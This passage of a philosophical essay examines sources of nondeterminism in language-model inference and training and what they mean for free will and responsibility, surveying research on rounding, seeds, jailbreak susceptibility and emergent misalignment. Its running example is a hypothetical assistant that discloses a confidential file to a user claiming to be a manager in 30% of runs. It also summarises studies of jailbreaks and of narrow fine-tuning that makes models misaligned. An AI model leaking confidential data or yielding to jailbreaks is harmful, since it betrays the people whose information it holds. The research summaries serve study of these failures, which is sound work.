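The rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide between two nearly tied tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding chose a different word each time, and the two answers diverged from there.

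Thinking Machines Lab ran a Qwen model with 235 billion weights on an ordinary serving system and asked it 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

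Those counts look like the results of sampling at odds of 992 to 8, but the decoder drew no random numbers. At temperature 0, the assistant might likewise disclose the file in some runs and decline in others if the first tokens of a disclosure and a refusal were close enough to a tie. Varied outcomes alone therefore do not show that any part of the system drew a random number.

To measure how much the effect changes test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, which is fewer than three problems. The length of its answer to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation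 of the same model's accuracy was about 1 point. The variation nearly disappeared when they switched the calculations to a 32-bit format.

Rounding can also change the output above temperature 0, because it shifts the probabilities and so moves the boundaries between the tokens' stretches of the interval. In the two-token example, a draw of 0.80 is too far from the boundary at 0.731 for rounding to change the token, but a draw of 0.73106 might not be. A long answer requires thousands of draws, so one of them may well land that close to a boundary. *CoRun* (2026) describes systems that return different answers to the same prompt even when the user fixes the seed and every sampling setting.

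### Engineering that makes runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up long sums so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The routines were slower, however. A job on a smaller model that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds at first, and 42 after some optimisation.

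Other engineers soon reduced the overhead. That same month the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, used the new routines to add a deterministic mode, which they describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the mode's overhead at about 34%. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard routines but fixes the batch size, adding padding when there are few requests. *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have all added related modes to the software that serves real users. Users of a commercial service may still not know whether such a mode is switched on.

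*DeepSeek-V4* extends the approach to training. In one part of the backward pass, each core writes to its own storage area, and a final step adds up the contents in a fixed order, which removes the race between cores. Its developers wanted the same numbers, to the last bit, throughout training and use, partly because a training failure is easier to diagnose if they can reproduce it. They report that the overhead is small.

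Rounding differences can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. The two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems under these conditions, and its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the engineers added a statistical correction for the mismatch, and also when they made the two programs agree exactly. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a similar statistical correction.

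With such tools, a developer could in principle repeat a whole training run and get the same weights. She could also replay the disclosure token by token if she had recorded the prompt, the software version and the state of the random number generator. For an assistant that uses tools, she would also need to restore its environment because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed doesn't prevent a database or web page from changing between runs.

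## Whether a pseudorandom number counts as indeterminism

The assistant discloses the confidential file in 30% of its runs, but an engineer who had recorded the right numbers could replay one of those runs and get the same disclosure every time. Whether the 30% counts as indeterminism depends on what "random" means, and people who discuss language models use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of "random"

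- An event can be unpredictable to an observer. This depends on what she knows. The next token may surprise a user, but it would not surprise someone who had the weights and the generator's current state.
- A sequence can be statistically patternless, so that every value turns up about as often as it should and earlier values give no clue to later ones. This concerns the numbers themselves, wherever they came from.
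- An outcome can be open at one level of description. The weights, the prompt and the temperature give disclosure a probability of 0.3, and nothing in that description settles how a particular run will go. A fuller description might settle it.
- An event can be objectively chancy, which means that its probability would remain for someone who knew the whole past and all the laws of nature.

Only objective chance conflicts with determinism. The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, although arithmetic fixes every digit. The output of a pseudorandom generator can also pass these tests, although the algorithm and seed determine it. Chance can also produce patterns. A fair quantum coin tossed twenty times would land heads every time in about one of every million attempts.

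The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a stricter standard, under which a sequence is random only if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Long pseudorandom sequences fail this standard no matter how many tests for randomness they pass, because the generator and its seed form a short program. *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, on the website Information Philosopher, cites Chaitin's work to argue that pseudorandomness is no substitute for quantum randomness.

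In everyday speech, "random" also suggests that something is pointless. *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (Dennett 1978) repeats David Wiggins's warning that "not causally determined" does not mean "arbitrary". Even if a disclosure was undetermined, the assistant may still have had a reason for it.

### Counting the seed among the causes

Suppose for now that the computer's arithmetic repeats exactly. By Hydari and Iqbal's induction, two copies of the assistant that start with the same weights, prompt, settings and generator state will then produce the same answer. The seed fixes that starting state, so the weights, prompt, settings and seed together fix the whole answer:

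P(disclose | weights, prompt, settings) = 0.3

P(disclose | weights, prompt, settings, seed) = 0 or 1

The 30% figure means that about three in ten seeds lead to a disclosure. The weights add no indeterminism, because the data, the code and the training seeds determined them too.

This shows that the computation is deterministic, not that the world is. The seed also has causes. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, mentions the time of execution, a number written into the source code and the output of some other program. If determinism is true, the past fixed all of these too. A pseudorandom generator adds no chance of its own, but it passes on any chance that went into its seed. If the seed came from the clock, and the moment the user pressed a key was objectively chancy, the disclosure was chancy too.

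Operating systems often build seeds from what engineers call hardware entropy, such as tiny irregularities in the timing of key presses and network traffic, or electrical noise in a circuit on the processor. Nobody outside the machine can predict these, and encryption depends on that unpredictability. Whether they are objectively chancy is a question for physics. The noise might come from a deterministic process too complicated to follow, or it might magnify quantum events.

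A quantum device is a better candidate for indeterminism than a pseudorandom number generator. It might fire single photons at a half-silvered mirror and record which way each one goes. In textbook quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines the photon's path. But some physicists and philosophers defend deterministic interpretations, and if they are right, this device doesn't produce objective chance either.

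Assuming they are wrong, it still matters how the engineers connect the device. If it supplies only the seed, the seed is the only chance event and determines everything the generator does afterwards, so a seed drawn in the morning fixes every draw the server makes that afternoon. If the device supplies each draw as the decoder needs it, each token is undetermined until its own draw.

Sampling with a seeded pseudorandom generator and sampling with fresh quantum draws also differ in which answers are possible. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, so it allows at most about 4.3 billion different answers to a given prompt. Suppose an answer contains 33 points at which either of two tokens could come next. That makes about 8.6 billion sequences, and at least half of them can never occur with the seeded generator, even though the softmax formula gives every one a positive probability. With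 fresh quantum draws, any of them could occur.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

A model that gives different answers to the same prompt under the same settings does not thereby show real indeterminism, though people sometimes take it as a sign of it. Determinism means that the same complete state leads to the same result, and a user who sends a prompt twice holds very little of that state fixed. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers about Richard Feynman from a decoder that drew no random numbers, while the other requests on the server varied. Two runs would count against determinism only if they started from exactly the same physical state and produced different results, and nobody can arrange that for a server.

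A run can be repeatable and still depend on chance. If an engineer records the draws from a quantum device and feeds them back in, the second run will match the first token for token, even though the original draws happened by chance.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, give much more weight to unrepeatable runs. They attribute these runs to rounding, the varying order in which parallel processors finish their work, and the chaotic behaviour of deep networks, which can magnify a tiny numerical difference into a different answer. They call the result "intrinsic indeterminism" and propose it as a possible basis for agency.

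Karelin and colleagues draw their reasoning from the study of artificial life. An engineer can stop an ordinary program and later restart it in exactly the same state, which makes the program in a sense immortal. Tom Froese, a co-author, had argued earlier that such a system has nothing at stake, so nothing can have value or meaning for it. Karelin and colleagues suggest that if no run of a large model can happen twice, each run is "mortal" and Froese's objection is weaker. They add that determinism would leave no room for meaning to affect behaviour.

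Their test requires more than noise. The system must also produce meaningful output that adapts to its context, and the randomness must contribute to this. If someone could remove the randomness without affecting the system's behaviour, it fails the test.

The weak point is the word "intrinsic". Karelin and colleagues themselves say that the variation can still be traced to its origin, and that deterministic algorithms exist but usually run more slowly. They are describing a loss of speed that companies prefer to avoid, which tells us little about whether the past and the laws of nature left more than one future open. Some objective chance may well get into a model this way, since the order in which processors finish could depend on heat and electrical noise, but the varying answers don't show that it does.

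Karelin and colleagues' own test also seems to count against them on rounding. When Thinking Machines Lab removed the rounding differences, one of its models still answered questions and another trained more smoothly than before. That is weak evidence about what large models need in general, but Karelin and colleagues' evidence is mainly that indeterminism and better performance arrived at about the same time. The case is stronger that deliberate randomness, such as shuffled training data, is useful, but ordinary pseudorandom numbers already provide it.

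### Replacing the generator with a quantum device

Two hypothetical copies of the assistant have the same weights and settings, but one samples with a seeded pseudorandom generator and the other with a quantum device that produces numbers with the same distribution. Both disclose the file in about 30% of runs. A user who sees only their answers could collect thousands and still be unable to tell the copies apart.

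Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions might include throwing a die and storing the result. Some people said that such a machine had free will, though Turing would not use the phrase himself. He wrote that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would produce a similar effect.

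The word "normally" is needed because someone who can restart both assistants from the same initial state will soon find the seeded one, which repeats itself. Someone who knows the algorithm could also try all 4.3 billion values of a short seed to see if one reproduces the answers. Information Philosopher similarly notes that codebreakers can exploit messages encrypted with pseudorandom numbers. But these tests require access to the machinery or a great deal of computing, and better generators resist the search for a seed. Nobody who relies on the assistant for ordinary work would notice the replacement.

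Daniel Dennett concluded that the difference between pseudorandomness and true indeterminism has no bearing on freedom. He argued this in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and in work with Christopher Taylor, including *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett, 2010). Their main example is a computer on which two chess programs play each other, with a pseudorandom generator varying the games. Restarting the computer produces the same varied series of games. A summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), also titled *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, explains that each game still shows something about what the programs can do.

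Suppose a chess program loses a game in which it failed to castle. To find out whether it could have castled, a programmer would look at similar positions in other games. If the program often castles in them, it could have castled in this game but didn't. If it never does, there may be a gap in its code. Replacing the program's pseudorandom numbers with random ones from a Geiger counter would change neither finding. Taylor and Dennett infer that indeterminism adds no "worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences".

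This depends on a view about what "could have" means. Taylor and Dennett discuss a footnote in which the philosopher J. L. Austin misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were". They reply that nobody tests such a claim by holding everything fixed. Austin himself appeals to further experiments, and conditions will be slightly different on any further attempt. On their account, "he could have holed it" means that he does hole it in some situations very similar to the actual one. Determinism allows that, since it fixes only what follows from exactly the same conditions.

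In this broad sense, the assistant that disclosed the file could have declined, whichever kind of generator it had, because it declines in 70% of very similar runs.

The libertarian means something narrower. Taylor and Dennett quote Carl Ginet, who holds that several alternatives are open to a person only if nothing that exists up to that moment stands in the way of any of them. Declining was not open to the seeded assistant in this sense, because the generator's state already existed and, together with the weights and the prompt, ruled out a refusal. Nothing that already existed ruled out a refusal by the assistant with the quantum device, so the two systems differ in the respect that matters to the libertarian, even though no user can tell them apart.

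She can add that a difference may affect what an agent deserves even if it doesn't change how the agent behaves. Ernie and Bernie also behave exactly alike, and philosophers still disagree about whether Ernie is less responsible because Diana designed him.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, examines how much Dennett can establish with his broad sense. Dennett argues that creatures in some deterministic worlds avoid harms, that whatever they avoid was avoidable, and that therefore not everything in those worlds is inevitable. Steward suggests that he has to assume the avoided harm could have happened. Determinism rules this out in the narrow sense, and in the broad sense it means only that the harm happens in worlds slightly different from the creature's own. She concludes that the argument supports at best a heavily qualified version of what Dennett wanted. She doesn't defend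 the narrow reading as an account of ordinary speech, and thinks that "can" and "could" are subtler than his framework allows.

The substitution argument shows that the kind of generator makes no practical difference to the assistant's abilities. To conclude that it makes no difference to responsibility, Dennett also needs the premise that only abilities of this kind matter, which libertarians reject. Their view has the awkward consequence that an engineer could turn an assistant that cannot be responsible into one that might be by replacing one small component, without changing anything the assistant can do. A libertarian can accept this if she treats openness as one requirement among several, though whether openness would give the assistant any more control is a further question. But anyone who hopes to answer the manipulation argument by saying that sampling left the assistant's future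 open needs the libertarian's kind of openness, which an ordinary pseudorandom generator doesn't provide.

### Open alternatives at the level of agency

Christian List, who takes much of his approach from Dennett, thinks that an agent can have open alternatives even if physics is deterministic. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and goals. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentional states must control what it does. He tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. When political scientists explain a vote, for instance, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from.

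List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, so a system that is deterministic at one level can still have alternatives at another. A micro-level description of a computer lists its binary operations, while a macro-level description mentions beliefs, goals and options. Many different micro-states fit the same macro-state. Suppose that micro-states m₁ and m₂ both count as "the assistant is considering whether to disclose the file", and that the machine's rules lead from m₁ to disclosure and from m₂ to refusal. Both outcomes are then possible given the macro-state, even though each micro-state allows only one. In a sampled model, m₁ and m₂ could differ only in the state of the pseudorandom generator.

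List thinks a system can be free without using random numbers or being unpredictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and his friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but the choice is still his. An assistant that refused every time at temperature 0 could have alternatives in the same sense.

He considers the objection that his conditions would make even a chess computer free, since it compares its legal moves and picks the best. He answers that we should attribute free will only where treating a system as an agent explains it better than the alternatives. A simple rule that leads from each position to the next explains the chess computer just as well. For a sufficiently complex AI system, such an explanation may be impractical.

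This answer has the odd consequence that the assistant might lose its free will if engineers found a practical way to explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs or goals, even though nothing in the assistant had changed. List can avoid this by treating a good explanation as evidence of a real capacity rather than as what constitutes it, and he allows for that reading. But then having a simpler explanation would not by itself show that the chess computer lacks the capacity.

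An incompatibilist will also say that openness at the macro-level is too easy to find. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, leave open where each molecule will go. List can reply that a gas is not an agent. That is true, but the reply depends mostly on agency rather than openness, and it does not answer the incompatibilist's complaint that the complete micro-state leaves the agent only one future.

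The 30% figure raises a difficulty for List's control condition. He holds that an intention controls an act if the agent would not have acted without it, and would also have acted on it in other similar circumstances. If the assistant has the same beliefs and goals in every run, those states cannot explain why it disclosed in this run and declined in another, because the draws made the difference. List could answer that the relevant intention forms later, in the assistant's written reasoning, and that the assistant nearly always discloses once it has settled on doing so. The draws would then influence which intention it forms, and that intention would control the act.

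None of this distinguishes the assistant from Professor Plum. List's conditions concern the capacities an agent has when it acts, and he rejects the demand that a free agent control everything that shaped it. Plum in Case 2 deliberates, has options at the level of agency and acts on his intentions, so he seems to meet the conditions as well as the assistant does. List thinks responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will, but Plum has that understanding too.

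### Whether the sampler belongs to the model

If the assistant disclosed the file to a user who claimed to be a manager, we can ask what it would have done had he claimed to be an auditor. Beckers shows that the answer depends on whether the sampling method counts as part of the model. Under what he calls the literal interpretation, it does, and each token is a function of the earlier text and a pseudorandom number. Under the idealised interpretation, each token is a random outcome with the probabilities that the model computed, however the software produces it.

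Suppose the decision depends on a single token, and the probability of disclosure is 0.3 for the manager and 0.4 for the auditor. The decoder discloses to the manager if its draw is below 0.3, and in this run the draw was. With the auditor, the same draw would certainly have led to disclosure if the decoder assigns disclosure to draws from 0 to 0.4, and to refusal if it assigns disclosure to draws from 0.6 to 1. Either decoder would disclose to auditors 40% of the time, so we couldn't tell from any record of their answers which outcome would have occurred.

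On the idealised interpretation the answer is just 40%, and anyone can estimate it by running the auditor's prompt many times. What happened with the manager makes no difference:

P\*(y\* | y, x, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

Here x is the actual prompt, y the actual answer, x\* a different prompt and y\* a possible answer to it. P\* is the probability that the model would have given y\* if it had received x\*.

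Beckers prefers this interpretation because the literal one makes trivial details matter. If the seed comes from the clock, also supposing that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday might change the most likely answer to the other prompt. He criticises an earlier method by Chatzi and colleagues for mixing the two interpretations. They replace the model's sampler with one that favours counterfactual answers close to the actual one. This assumes that the sampler is not part of the model, but they still represent the whole system as deterministic.

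The idealised interpretation seems right for questions about the assistant's dispositions, since the day of the week is irrelevant to whether it trusts auditors too easily. But this interpretation doesn't support a libertarian view of free will. Beckers says that almost all computers are deterministic machines, and he ignores the generator because it is irrelevant to his purpose, not because its output is a matter of chance. His account also implies that if the prompt had been the same, the answer would have been the same, since the actual run shows how the sampling turned out for that prompt.

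The libertarian asks whether the assistant could have declined given exactly the same past. The generator's state was part of that past, whether it counts as part of the assistant or of its surroundings.

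## How much a model's behaviour depends on the training seed

The training seed is the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. With a different seed, the same training plan might have produced an assistant that disclosed the file in 28%, 3% or 70% of runs. Nobody can tell from the plan alone how much these assistants would differ. Researchers study this by training a model several times with the same data, architecture and objective, changing only the seed, and comparing the results.

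McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's early language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples. On new examples like those in the training set, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relies only on shared words can do well on ordinary examples and still fail on these. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on data like the training data. Such a procedure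 doesn't select for the model that has learned the right rule, so an arbitrary detail like the seed can determine which model the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

### Average scores

Average scores usually change very little from seed to seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a large public set of repeated pretraining runs, with ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was divided into batches. Models of the same size nearly always got similar scores on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, in which the training error suddenly jumped and the finished models did clearly worse.

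Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, so van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. These were small models that made many mistakes. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, which were better at their task, agreed on 93.1% of ordinary examples.

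Some of the variation in average scores can arise because a model happens to suit the questions in a particular test, not because it is more accurate overall. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of accuracy over all examples of that kind was 0.21 points. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected differences in overall accuracy. Average scores are therefore often stable across seeds, but not always, and a larger model can vary more than a smaller one.

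A finer comparison uses the probabilities that models assign to each possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over every token s, and p and q are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is zero when the models assign the same probabilities. If one assistant discloses with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1, the divergence is about 0.15 (using natural logarithms).

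The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew less alike as they began to use context, even though each was still getting better at predicting text. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". They ended up less alike on rare tokens than they had been before training.

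### Refusals of harmful requests

Behaviour in unusual situations can change much more than average scores do. The most detailed evidence about refusals comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that presents a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues started with 75 billion-weight models, from three pretraining seeds for each of 25 collections of text. They safety-trained two versions of each model on the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models were weak on exactly the same prompts.

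| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different order of safety examples | 0.984 |
| Same data, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data and different pretraining runs | 0.779 |

Most of the drop came with the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. A correlation of 0.811 is still fairly high, partly because all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks.

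The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in a model's overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though the margins of error are wide. A single model's rate typically differed by about 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. If the assistant resembles these models, a new pretraining seed might shift its overall refusal rate by only a few percentage points and still change whether it usually discloses this file in response to this prompt.

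The software that judged the answers missed many refusals. It estimated the average failure rate at 52.8%, while a check by hand suggested 27.8%. But two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models, and again found more agreement between models from the same pretraining run.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. The starting weights and data order were identical, so apart from hardware and software, the runs could differ only through nondeterministic GPU calculations. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models from one pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore produced models only slightly more alike than changing it did. The experiment used one seed and one collection of text, but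 it suggests that reusing a seed does little to determine which jailbreaks work unless the developer also makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable, as DeepSeek-V4's developers did.

Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, though the measured effects are smaller. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tuning seeds for each combination of model and data. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful every time, but by different amounts. The largest variation was in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse. The largest gaps between seeds were 8.0 percentage points for refusing harmless requests, 4.1 for refusing political ones, and 2.3 for giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Testing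 more than two seeds could reveal wider gaps.

### What sets the size of the spread

How much a model's behaviour varies across training seeds depends on the developer's choices, including model size and the contents of the training data.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten seeds for each size of PolyPythias model. In one task, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9, then a second count that stopped at 8, and had to predict the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. The ability appeared suddenly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the change, most of the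 ability appeared there too. A developer who stopped all ten runs at the same early step could find the ability in some models and not in others, although the others might only have needed more training.

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of the distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a trained Qwen model with half a billion weights, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further, using 80 seeds for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. With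 a model three times as large, all the runs reached that level at only 10%. The models' overall training error formed a single smooth cluster instead of two groups.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, works for simple sentences but would wrongly move "can" in this one. The training questions fitted both rules, although other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models applied it every time, and a few never did. The three-layer models mostly applied it about 70% of the time. Here the larger models differed more from one another because they had the capacity to learn either rule consistently.

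*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a similar division among McCoy and colleagues' BERT models. The models that handled word order fairly well ended training in a different region of low training error from those that relied on shared words. Averaging over such groups can produce a figure that describes almost none of the models.

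These experiments mostly didn't vary the training objective, so their evidence about its effect is less direct. But the BERT results fit D'Amour and colleagues' account well. Across seeds, accuracy varied by 1.2 percentage points on the kind of example for which the objective rewarded correct answers, and by 66 points on examples with swapped subjects and objects, which the training data largely didn't test. On this account, a developer who trained the assistant on many realistic requests for confidential files should get similar disclosure rates from different seeds. If she trained it only to be generally helpful and discreet, she would have less reason to expect similar rates.

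### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a good case for studying the effects of the seed because the bad behaviour is very different from anything in the fine-tuning data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in 12 open models, using two seeds for all but one. For each seed, it gives the alignment score of a model fine-tuned on secure examples minus that of a model fine-tuned on insecure ones, so a positive number means that the insecure examples did damage. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. The remaining seven showed no such effect. Six of the models with two seeds give an idea of the range:

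| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (not significant) | −0.37 |

In the three models with mixed results, the seed may have changed only the size of the effect, rather than whether they became misaligned. The differences between seeds may also be measurement noise. All three models moved in the same direction with both seeds, and the first Llama-3.1-70B result only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The choice of model seems to matter more than the seed, since DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a large effect both times and several other models showed none.

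Seeds are harder to compare when the behaviour is rare. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. If a model's true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 200 answers will contain no misaligned ones about 37% of the time. One seed could therefore appear to produce a safe model and another an unsafe one, even if both models misbehave equally often.

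Many published comparisons cannot separate the seed's effect from other causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests 104 combinations of eight models and 13 datasets and finds large differences in how susceptible the models are. It used one seed per combination and acknowledges that its error estimates therefore leave out much of the variation between runs.

Some of that variation probably comes from the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training examples, but not their content, can strengthen or weaken the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. Two laboratories may therefore disagree about whether a model becomes misaligned because they formatted their examples differently, rather than because of chance.

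*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives more reason to think that the outcome is largely determined before fine-tuning starts. Varying the learning schedule produced no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The original model's internal activations also helped to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Changing the learning schedule differs from changing the seed, so these results don't rule out large seed effects, but they count against the idea that fine-tuning could just as easily produce very different characters.

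### Similar representations in separate runs

Models trained from different seeds can also be surprisingly similar internally. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech, names and topics from their models' internal activations. For models of a given size, the classifiers did about equally well across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds the same large-scale internal organisation in small language models trained from four different seeds.

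The resemblance can extend to models that have much less in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained separately on different languages. Their representations of translated sentences had similar geometry, so a mathematical mapping could match one model's representations to another's. The match improved with more data and larger models. If the structure of language and the world leads every training run to similar concepts, the seed may have little influence on what a model knows.

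The strength of this convergence depends on how it is measured, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights scored higher on one common similarity index (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared architecture rather than from training. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and they still disagreed in their reasoning.

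This fits the results about refusals. Two assistants could both represent a file as confidential and a user as untrustworthy, yet weigh these facts differently when deciding whether to disclose the file. Similar representations are evidence that the assistants understand the request the same way, but the developer would still have to test both to find out how each one behaves.

### Larger models and objective chance

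Most of these results come from small models, because repeating a pretraining run takes so much computation. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier project that pretrained a 7-billion-weight model ten times, with each run taking about 15,000 hours of GPU time. The largest current models have hundreds of times as many weights, and their developers rarely, if ever, publish repeated pretraining runs. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, which is why the emergent misalignment results include a model with 671 billion weights. However, those runs all began from the same pretrained weights.

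Extrapolating from the small models is risky. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models grew more alike late in training, and Baherwani and colleagues' larger models learned the counting task more reliably. But the larger BERT varied more than the smaller one, and so did Zhao and colleagues' six-layer models. Chang and colleagues tried three sizes, from 150 million to a billion weights, and found that at each size a new pretraining seed changed which jailbreaks worked. That range is narrow compared with the difference in size between their models and a frontier model.

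None of this variation, however large, is evidence of objective chance. The two seeds in *Safety for Whom?*, for example, were the numbers 42 and 123. The different refusal rates show that training is sensitive to its starting point, as many deterministic processes are. Runs that start from the same seed and then diverge aren't evidence of objective chance either, for the same reason that a finished model's unrepeatable answers aren't.

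## Manipulation that had a chance of failing

Suppose that objectively chancy quantum draws replace every pseudorandom number in the assistant's training and answers, so that nothing determines whether it discloses the file. If Plum is blameless only because he was determined, the assistant does not share his excuse. Philosophers have tested whether determinism is the only excuse for the human victims, Plum and Ernie, by rewriting their stories so that the manipulators might have failed. If the victim still looks blameless, determinism cannot be the only reason for excusing him.

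### Victims who might have collapsed instead

In 2005, Alfred Mele changed Pereboom's cases so that the manipulation could fail. In his versions, as described in Cyr's *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2020), there is a tiny chance that Plum will be incapacitated instead of doing what his manipulators want. Plum is not incapacitated, and he kills White as planned. Nothing determined that he would, but he seems no more to blame than in the original cases. Mele concluded that determinism cannot be the best explanation of Plum's lack of freedom, which leaves manipulation as the obvious candidate.

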